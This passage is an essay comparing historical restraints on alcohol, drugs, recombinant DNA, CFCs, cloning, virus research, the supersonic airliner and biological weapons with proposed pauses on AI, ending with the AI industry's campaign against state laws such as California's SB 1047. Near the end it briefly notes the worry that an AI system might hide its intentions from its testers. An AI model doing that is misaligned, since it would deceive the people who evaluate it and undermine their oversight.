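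Sales figures exclude bootleg liquor, which probably explains why the 1934 figure is so far below Miron and Zwiebel's estimate. The choice of baseline also matters, because bans in many states and government limits on distilling during the First World War were already reducing drinking before 1920. Sales passed the 1916–19 level in 1942 but did not stay above the 1911–15 level until the 1970s.

Prohibition is the only constitutional amendment that Americans have ever repealed, but there is no sign that the backlash against it led them to drink more than they had before. For decades after repeal, they drank less. The Depression kept sales down in the 1930s, so Prohibition doesn't explain the whole gap. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) suggests that the ban reduced drinking only modestly and might even have increased it, perhaps by making alcohol a forbidden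 fruit. If the ban did give people a lasting taste for alcohol, the effect was too weak to show in later sales.

There was also no jump when the ban ended. This is only weak evidence against an overhang in AI, because beer in 1933 was much the same as in 1919.

### Who paid for repeal

William Stayton, a former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918. It had little money until some very rich men took an interest in the mid-1920s. Kyvig found in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979) that three du Pont brothers, whose family controlled a chemical company and General Motors, gave the association almost $400,000 between 1928 and 1932. They and four other donors supplied nearly 29% of its income, although more than nine in ten donations were small.

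These men worried that a federal government able to close one industry without compensation could interfere with theirs. Irénée du Pont also complained that companies were paying taxes on their profits to replace lost liquor taxes.

Several leaders of the campaign for repeal, including Pierre du Pont, had once supported the ban. Henry Joy, a former president of the Packard car company, had given money to the Anti-Saloon League, the main group that had campaigned for Prohibition. His opposition to the ban hardened after federal agents searched his boathouse and took eleven bottles of beer from an elderly watchman.

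The most famous convert was John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller whose family had been among the League's biggest donors. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* describes the June 1932 open letter in which Rockefeller called for repeal. One reason he gave was that drinking had increased, which later research contradicts. A restraint on AI could lose supporters in the same way if news of evasion convinced them that it had failed, even though it was still slowing most developers down.

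Money probably didn't decide the outcome. Kyvig calculates that the association's income over the six years before repeal roughly equalled one year's budget for the Anti-Saloon League near the end of its campaign for Prohibition. Blocker points out that in 1928, after years of argument about federal power and crime, voters still elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition. They changed their minds in the Depression, when repeal promised jobs and tax revenue. By then the association and a women's group, which according to Gale had recruited over a million members, could direct this new support towards specially elected state conventions, which ratified repeal within months.

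Campaigners against alcohol lost ground in other ways. Federal alcohol policy stopped addressing public health, and the belief that Prohibition failed became a standard argument against restricting tobacco and guns. Blocker thinks this belief is wrong and that a milder law might have satisfied voters in 1933. If AI campaigners won a very strict ban that soon collapsed, their successors might find it harder to get even modest rules.

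### Parents against marijuana

Between 1973 and 1978 a dozen states, with over a third of the US population, removed or greatly reduced the penalties for possessing marijuana. President Carter's drug adviser wanted to go further, according to The New York Review of Books. Shops began selling pipes and other equipment, some of it aimed at children. By 1979, 11% of high school seniors said they smoked marijuana every day.

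*Just Say Know*, the historian Emily Dufton's dissertation, traces the response. In 1976 Marsha Schuchard, an Atlanta mother, discovered that her 13-year-old daughter was smoking marijuana. She began organising other parents, and the idea spread to more than 4,000 local groups. Schuchard was a liberal with a doctorate, and The New Republic reports that she began by campaigning against the pipe trade. The groups later formed a national federation, lobbied Congress and allied with First Lady Nancy Reagan. By 1983 their members were helping to direct federal drug education.

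Federal law became much harsher in the same decade. In 1986 Congress set a minimum sentence of five years for dealing in 100 kilograms of marijuana. The parents' movement had helped to create the public mood behind that law, but crack cocaine was the more immediate reason for it. Alaskan voters brought back penalties for possession in 1990. Most of the other states that had relaxed their marijuana laws kept the lighter penalties, but no new state joined them until Nevada in 2001. So the parents' movement mainly stopped lighter laws from spreading to more states.

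Dufton notes that teenage marijuana use fell sharply after the parents' campaign. Daily use among final-year students had already dropped to about 6% by 1982, before much of the federal effort began, and reached about 2% in 1992, by which time the movement had died out. In 1996 Californians voted to allow medical marijuana, after a campaign that prominently featured AIDS and cancer patients. Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, and Dufton, in *Grass Roots*, counts 24 states that have now done so.

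Marijuana use, unlike alcohol use, eventually rose above its earlier level. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins estimated that 17.7 million Americans used it daily or almost daily in 2022, compared with 0.9 million in 1992. But this growth came a generation after the parents organised, and it followed legalisation and the arrival of a commercial industry. Without their campaign, more states would probably have relaxed their laws in the 1980s, and heavy use might have spread sooner.

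Dufton told Merry Jane that it is easier to rally people against something than for it. This would favour whichever side is resisting a change. It would therefore work against both people who want a new moratorium on AI and companies that want Congress to override state AI laws that parents like.

### Oregon's Measure 110

In November 2020, more than 58% of Oregon voters approved Measure 110. From February 2021, possessing a small amount of any drug, including heroin, was no longer a crime, though selling drugs remained illegal. Police could issue a fine of up to $100 for possession, which a person could avoid by completing a health assessment. The measure also directed marijuana taxes towards treatment, but treatment services expanded too slowly to meet the need.

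Overdose deaths in Oregon rose by about half in 2021, and people complained about drug use in the streets. By April 2023, 63% of voters wanted to restore criminal penalties for drug possession, according to a poll cited by OPB (2023). That September, a group of business and political leaders filed two ballot initiatives to do so. The legislature acted first, and in spring 2024 it made possession a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024). The change took effect that September. The repeal was partial because the money for treatment remained.

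Researchers disagree about whether Measure 110 caused any of the deaths. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, flooded Oregon's drug market at almost the same time as the measure took effect. It had reached New England around 2014 and spread west. Before the measure took effect, deaths involving illicit fentanyl in the western states rose 94% between July 2019 and December 2020, according to *It wasn’t here, and now it is. It’s everywhere*.

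The main studies compare Oregon with a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted mix of other states whose overdose rates had followed a similar path until 2021.

| Study | Period | Estimated effect on deaths in Oregon | Adjusted for fentanyl? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?* | Feb–Dec 2021 | 181 more (23%) | No |
| Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose* | Feb 2021–Mar 2022 | About 11 more a month, not statistically significant | No |
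| Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* | 2021–22 | Between 289 fewer and 117 more | Yes |
| Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* | 2021–23 | About 1,186 more | Tested several measures |

Joshi and colleagues disagree with Spencer less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Their estimate of eleven extra deaths a month is about two-thirds of Spencer's. But 12 of the 49 other places they tested showed a gap at least as unusual as Oregon's, so they couldn't rule out chance.

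Zoorob and colleagues found an increase of about 310 deaths over two years before adjusting for the spread of fentanyl, and no significant change after the adjustment. They measured that spread by fentanyl's share of the drugs that police send to laboratories. Hall and colleagues object that decriminalization could have changed this share. For example, a laboratory might receive 1,000 samples, 200 of them fentanyl. If police stop arresting people for possession and 400 of the other samples never arrive, fentanyl's share rises from 20% to 33% although the supply is the same. The adjustment would then attribute to fentanyl deaths that decriminalization caused. Hall and colleagues report that adjusting with other measures of fentanyl still leaves an increase in deaths.

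Their results for neighbouring Washington don't settle the matter. A court struck down the state's possession law in February 2021, and the legislature restored milder penalties within months. Hall and colleagues still estimate 1,895 extra deaths there through 2023. That could mean the milder law was too weak, or that their method wrongly attributes some fentanyl deaths to the policy.

Prohibition and Measure 110 were already in force when the Depression and fentanyl arrived, and each lost support during the crisis that followed. Oregon's voters turned against Measure 110 before researchers had settled its effects. An AI moratorium could also lose support if it coincided with a stock market crash, whether or not it had caused the crash.

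### Stronger drugs and new ones

Opponents of drug bans often argue that bans push people towards stronger products, an effect they call the "iron law of prohibition". Avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal drug, so sellers prefer products that are strong for their volume. A crate of whiskey contains roughly nine times as much alcohol as the same volume of beer.

Prices under Prohibition fit this. An analysis for the Cato Institute, which favours legalisation, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by only 270%, and that Americans drank more spirits than before. Blocker agrees that consumption of spirits rose relative to beer but says that the volume of spirits stayed below its earlier level. Illegal drink could also be poisonous. Jacks and his co-authors (2020) found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% in cities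 after repeal, and linked this to contaminated alcohol. But infant deaths rose by more, so they thought repeal had probably harmed public health overall.

Fentanyl is the best modern example of how a ban encourages smugglers to sell stronger drugs, since they need far less of it than of heroin. Oregon's Measure 110, which decriminalized possession of small amounts of drugs, left this incentive in place because selling was still a crime. But drugs can also get stronger without a ban. Legal marijuana shops sell extracts many times stronger than anything common in the 1970s because customers want them.

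The evidence that bans lead to new substances is stronger. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration banned several synthetic cannabinoids, which are lab-made chemicals that affect the brain somewhat as marijuana does. Manufacturers switched to others, including XLR-11, and when the agency banned that in 2013 they switched again. By the end of 2024 the EU's drugs agency was tracking more than 1,000 new drugs of all kinds. Some would have appeared anyway, since chemists also look for new effects. But researchers at Washington State University found that poison centres received 37% fewer reports about synthetic cannabinoids in states where recreational marijuana was legal, which suggests that many users had wanted a substitute for the banned plant.

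Broader bans help limit new variants. The United States banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl as a group in 2018, and China did the same in 2019. New variants became much rarer, but ordinary fentanyl kept spreading, and sellers began offering nitazenes, an unrelated family of opioids that the bans did not cover.

A law that limits the computing power used to train AI could prompt a similar response. Developers could train just below the limit or turn to the more efficient methods that worried Elmore. A limit based on what a model can do would be harder to design around, but a regulator would have to measure capabilities reliably.

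### Why AI is easier to police than alcohol

Anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket can make alcohol. In the year to June 1926, federal agents seized distilling or fermenting equipment about 160,000 times, according to Kyvig, but plenty of alcohol still reached drinkers. Demand for other drugs is also very large. *Community supervision during Oregon’s partial decriminalization Measure 110* cites an estimate that 64 million people worldwide had drug use disorders in 2023.

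Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models. They need tens of thousands of advanced chips, most of which one Taiwanese company makes, and data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than under alcohol or drug prohibition. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, too few for one of the largest training runs.

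But a foreign government can protect a data center in a way that nobody protected bootleggers' stills, so AI work could still move abroad, as Belrose feared. The number of people to police would also grow as chips became cheaper and copies of stolen or published models spread.

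## Restraints on technology that lasted

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose. She expected politicians to lift a pause too hastily, but he worried that they might never lift it. He noted that scientists or governments soon lifted some past moratoria, including the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 US pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others became indefinite bans, such as those on cloning humans and on editing the genes of human embryos.

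Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He expected governments to keep extending a temporary pause because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. The overhang Belrose feared could also prolong a pause, because restarting would look more dangerous each year as the overhang grew. Barnett thought a very long pause would do more harm than good, but it would slow AI rather than speed it up.

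His classes don't fit every case. He put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among the lasting ones, though it collapsed in 1961 and the treaty that followed allowed underground tests.

### Seven months without recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 an alarmed colleague telephoned Berg, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

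In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Several signatories worked in the field and risked missing discoveries by waiting. The halt had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say everyone observed it. They helped to organise the effort, so their account may be favourable, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also reports that everyone complied.

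The halt ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that they voted overwhelmingly for the statement that work should proceed with safeguards and "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final document. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume without the strict categories that one working group had proposed.

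In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and assigned each a level of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. The guidelines also required many experiments to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. Companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

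The scientists' warning led other people to demand more restraint than the scientists had asked for. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, stopped the riskier experiments for several months. Members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, writes that the agreements reached at Asilomar were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978. Most recombinant DNA experiments are unregulated today because millions of them have caused no known harm to public health.

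Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, in the middle of the halt. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the university was hurrying to meet a filing deadline set by its scientists' earlier publications. That deadline would explain the timing, which might otherwise look like acceleration.

The other event was a race to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules confined work with natural human genes to the most secure laboratories, so one team, led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard, had to use a laboratory in Britain. Another, in San Francisco, used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and eventually destroyed the results. Genentech, a new company, avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and won the race in 1978. Arthur Riggs, a hospital scientist who helped to make the gene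 under contract, said later that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have won. But the rules probably didn't make insulin arrive sooner, because they delayed two of the three teams.

Barnett's label therefore fits the halt but not the rules that replaced it. Asilomar is also a weak precedent for a long ban on AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a sign that scientists may accept such bans voluntarily. The 1974 halt covered two kinds of experiment for seven months, and the people who complied expected to resume the work. The proposed agreement would also restrict research on better AI algorithms, and its text warns that even five years might not be long enough.

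### Why DuPont changed sides

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups campaigned against spray cans, many shoppers stopped buying them, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

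DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, opposed further limits for years. Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*, claims that the company suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan took office because it no longer expected regulation. If that is right, DuPont had been looking for a substitute because it expected to be regulated.

Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont (1986) then said that substitutes could be available in large quantities in about five years if the market or the government provided an incentive. That year the company publicly supported an international limit.

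Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's support for a treaty limiting CFCs mainly to its commercial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the company could expect a new and better market for substitutes. It also faced the threat of American rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors, while a treaty would cover them too. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so it could afford to lose them.

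In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont was still resisting faster cuts in early March 1988. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company promised to stop making CFCs. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. DuPont made its promise before it had all the replacements, but it was ahead of its competitors in developing them.

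Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol only a partial solution and gives more credit to the changes that followed. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. In 1992 they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

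Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. The ozone layer is recovering, although some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to limit in 2016.

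An AI company would find it much harder to follow DuPont's example. Some leading labs sell little except AI models, so they have no other business to rely on. AI companies also have more money to fight restrictions. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay about past protests against technologies, objects that none of its cases faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The 1988 CFC market was worth roughly $7 billion a year in today's money, about a ninth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026.

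### Cloned babies and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Many scientists agreed, because such a low success rate would mean miscarriages and sick babies.

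Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a baby. The US Congress never did, because supporters of a ban couldn't agree on whether it should also cover cloned embryos for medical research. Even so, nearly thirty years later, there is still no verified case of a cloned baby.

Hardly anyone stood to lose from the bans on cloning people. Infertile people could already use fertility treatment and donated eggs, and no industry depended on it. The bans also allowed most related research. Scientists made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technique kept improving while its most feared use stayed banned. A ban on deploying some kinds of AI, with no limit on training, might similarly prevent those uses while the technology kept improving.

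Gene editing has tested the norm more severely. *Trust in Science* points out that calls to ban the editing of human embryos followed the same course as the 1974 halt, from private discussions to a published letter and then a large conference. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The violation also led China to tighten its ban by making the practice a crime.

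He Jiankui's experiment was also easy to discover, because he wanted credit for it. The ban may face more pressure now, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to develop embryo editing.

### A pause on virus research that came back

In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments might help predict a pandemic but could also start one. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year from January 2012.

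Pressure for a longer halt grew in 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. One group of scientists asked for the most dangerous experiments to stop, and another organised to defend the work. That October the White House paused new funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause affected about twenty projects, roughly half of which later got exemptions. In December 2017 the government lifted it and began reviewing such projects individually.

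Up to that point, the case fits Barnett's first class, although three years is not very quick. But many Americans came to suspect that Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" experiments of this type until his advisers wrote a new policy, and to stop funding them in countries such as China. The advisers missed their 120-day deadline.

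Both pauses worked through government grants, so a virologist with private money, or one in another country with local funding, could carry on. The people with most to lose were a small group of specialists, who could often do safer experiments instead. Their lobbying helped end the first pause, but there is no sign that it left them with looser rules than they had before 2014.

### The airliner Congress stopped paying for

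President Kennedy backed an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, largely because Britain and France had agreed to build one, Concorde. The government paid most of the development costs, and Boeing won the contract. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded a group to campaign against sonic booms. Environmental organisations joined the campaign, and several economists argued that the plane would never pay for itself.

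Boeing and its workers had the most to lose if the American supersonic airliner was cancelled, and trade unions lobbied hard for the project. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to end its funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive the project in May, but restarting it would have been very expensive and the Senate refused. In 1973 the government also banned civilian supersonic flights over land.

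The United States dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner while its rivals kept going, the situation that worries critics of a one-sided AI pause. It lost almost nothing, because only fourteen Concordes entered airline service and the Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. Officials who want to stay in a race tend to assume that winning is worthwhile, but the economists who doubted this about supersonic airliners were right. A powerful AI system, however, would be far more useful to a rival than Concorde was.

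In June 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land. Companies that hoped to build quieter supersonic planes had pressed for this, so the change came more from new technology than from lingering anger at Shurcliff's campaign against sonic booms.

### What the Soviet Union did after signing

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been urging the government to do so, and officials doubted that biological weapons were of much use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

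The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its work included trying to engineer bacteria that would resist antibiotics, one of the kinds of work that Berg's letter had asked scientists to put off. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

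The treaty did not provide for inspections or an organisation to carry them out. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cheating was also hard to detect, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Soviet scientists who objected could not publish a letter or talk to a journalist.

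The treaty may have made the Soviet programme larger. A secret weapon is worth more if rivals have given theirs up, and American double agents had earlier fed Moscow false information that may have convinced it that the United States was cheating too. But Soviet biologists also used the military's money to catch up with Western genetics, and would have wanted it even without a treaty. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a restraint that made a competitor speed up, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the expansion the treaty caused.

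Imperiale and Casadevall still call the convention a remarkable achievement. It has 188 members, and they know of no documented biological attack by one state on another in its first fifty years. They don't mention the Soviet programme. Their evidence concerns the use of these weapons, and Biopreparat shows that a country can make large amounts of a weapon without using it. Developing AI might itself be dangerous, so a treaty that prevented only its use would do much less good.

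*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for AI because both have inspectors. By 2023, the chemical weapons inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria hid some of its chemical weapons and used them after joining the treaty.

### Comparing the cases

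The table compares the six cases on conditions that people often say help a restraint last. Some entries are matters of judgement. The last row describes a halt on training AI models above a set size.

| Case | Substitute exists | Few producers | Little military value | Others can check compliance | Limited scope | Leadership from inside the field | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
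| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | No, but one main funder | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Halt lasted seven months; strict rules until late 1978 |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes, within years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lasted and became stricter |
| Cloning babies, 1997 | Yes, for most people | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Dangerous virus research, 2014 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, but divided | Lifted in 2017; new pause in 2025 |
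| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes, ordinary jets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Project never revived |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, nuclear weapons | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Halt on large AI training runs | Partly, smaller models | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | — |

The evidence is strongest for the importance of checking compliance. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, the only one of these agreements that gave outsiders no practical way to check. But the Soviets also thought biological weapons had military value, so this case alone doesn't establish which condition mattered more. The 1963 nuclear test treaty helps to separate the two conditions. Atmospheric tests had enormous military value, but other countries could detect them, and the three original signatories kept their promise not to carry them out.

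Having a substitute also seems to help a restraint last. Refrigerator makers had other chemicals, airlines had ordinary jets, Austria replaced its nuclear power station with coal, and European farmers could feed their animals imported GM soy. But a substitute isn't enough on its own, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones.

Restraints led by scientists in the field have a more mixed record. Scientists can start a halt within weeks, without waiting for a law, and their colleagues are likely to believe them. But the DNA researchers and many virologists wanted to resume their research, and they had the expertise to argue that it was safe. Scientists' support for a ban lasted in cloning, where few of them wanted to do the banned work. Most AI researchers at the leading companies want to build better models, so a pause that depended on their goodwill would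 probably be short.

CFCs were easier to phase out because they had few producers, though recombinant DNA suggests that having a single main funder can also make restraint easier. Every successful case was limited in scope. The failure of Prohibition is consistent with this, since it took away something that millions of people used every week.

Six cases are too few to establish which conditions are necessary, because six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways.

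### The cases people forget and the ones they choose

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. Dangerous weapons that countries built are much better known than those they decided not to build. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its backers gave it up because of risk, cost or politics.

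Some of his examples are doubtful. He says electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Weak batteries are a much simpler explanation, and they would also have made touring difficult. If a technology failed because it was worse, its failure is no evidence that people can restrain a good one.

A list of successful restraints is also biased because it leaves out the attempts that failed. In October 1949 a committee of leading American nuclear scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. This attempt was led from inside the field, had a narrow scope and involved only two likely producers. Three months later President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue, partly because the Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb. Military value would look more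 important if the table included more cases like this one.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an attempt to choose cases more carefully. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that some people had strong reasons to develop but held back from, such as geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). This should screen out cases where people gave up little by stopping, as with the supersonic airliner, but it still selects cases where people showed restraint.

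Maas was cautious about applying this history to AI. Past restraint often involved technologies that needed long and uncertain effort before they earned any money, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. He thought all of these features were absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since he wrote in 2022, but AI companies now earn far more from each intermediate advance.

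Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including strategic value and how easily others can check compliance, and finds AI less favourable to control on most of them. The ratings are one author's qualitative judgements. They also compare AI with cases where arms control succeeded, so they show only that AI would be harder to control, not that it would be too hard.

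Barnett's worry about how a pause would end has received less attention. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looks at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Most only specify how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke suggests that an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI start with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. A simple expiry date would be easier to agree on, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could prepare a rush, and lobbyists could target the renewal vote. Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest large AI data center took about that long to build. If an outsider began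 building one, the members would have time to respond.

The NIH committee that oversaw the recombinant DNA guidelines did a similar job. It could ease the guidelines as evidence accumulated because researchers were able to test altered bacteria in sealed laboratories and found them mostly harmless. Barnett doubts that a comparable test exists for an AI system that might hide its intentions from its testers.

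## The AI industry's political counter-campaign and its results

Most of the restraints that lasted threatened few people who had much to lose. Restraints on AI threaten, or at least worry, some of the richest companies in the world, and since 2024 several of them and their investors have organised against laws that would restrict them. People who warn about backlash usually mean this kind of organised opposition. It now extends from a fight over one California bill to a national election, which allows a comparison of the industry's aims with the results.

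### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill sponsored by groups worried about catastrophic risk, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of at least $500 million in damage. Developers that met these conditions could still have trained models of any size, so the bill was not a pause.

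The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also asked for the bill to be dropped or vetoed, and some academics feared that it would discourage developers from publishing their models. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He feared it would stifle innovation and thought it was too broad, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting might do more harm.

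The opponents' victory was partial. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic supported. Wiener wrote it too, but left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because of the veto, safety advocates lost a year and the strictest parts of their bill. They still ended up with more regulation than before, and SB 53 would probably not exist if nobody had written SB 1047.

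### Attempts to override state laws

State legislators introduced around a thousand AI bills in 2025. Most dealt with matters such as faked images, hiring software and chatbots for children, and had little to do with slowing AI down. Fighting bills one state at a time is expensive, and many AI companies wanted Congress to replace differing state rules with a single national standard.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium offered almost nothing in return, since there was no federal AI law to replace the state laws. State attorneys general from both parties and a number of Republican governors objected. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband money, then by cutting it to five years. On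 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to strike it. Her state has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

Republican leaders in the House tried to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to create a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed other agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states with laws they considered burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order's effect depends mainly on judges and on how much it deters state legislators.

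The next attempt to override state AI laws offered federal rules for large developers in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. It would also have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

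Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft would have overridden other state laws outright, such as a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go beyond the federal rules. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan.

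Within a year, supporters of an override had shortened it from ten years to three, narrowed it from nearly all AI laws to laws on development, and gone from proposing no federal duties to proposing some fairly serious ones. The food industry made a similar retreat in 2016, when it accepted a mandatory federal label in exchange for overriding Vermont's.

### Two networks of super PACs

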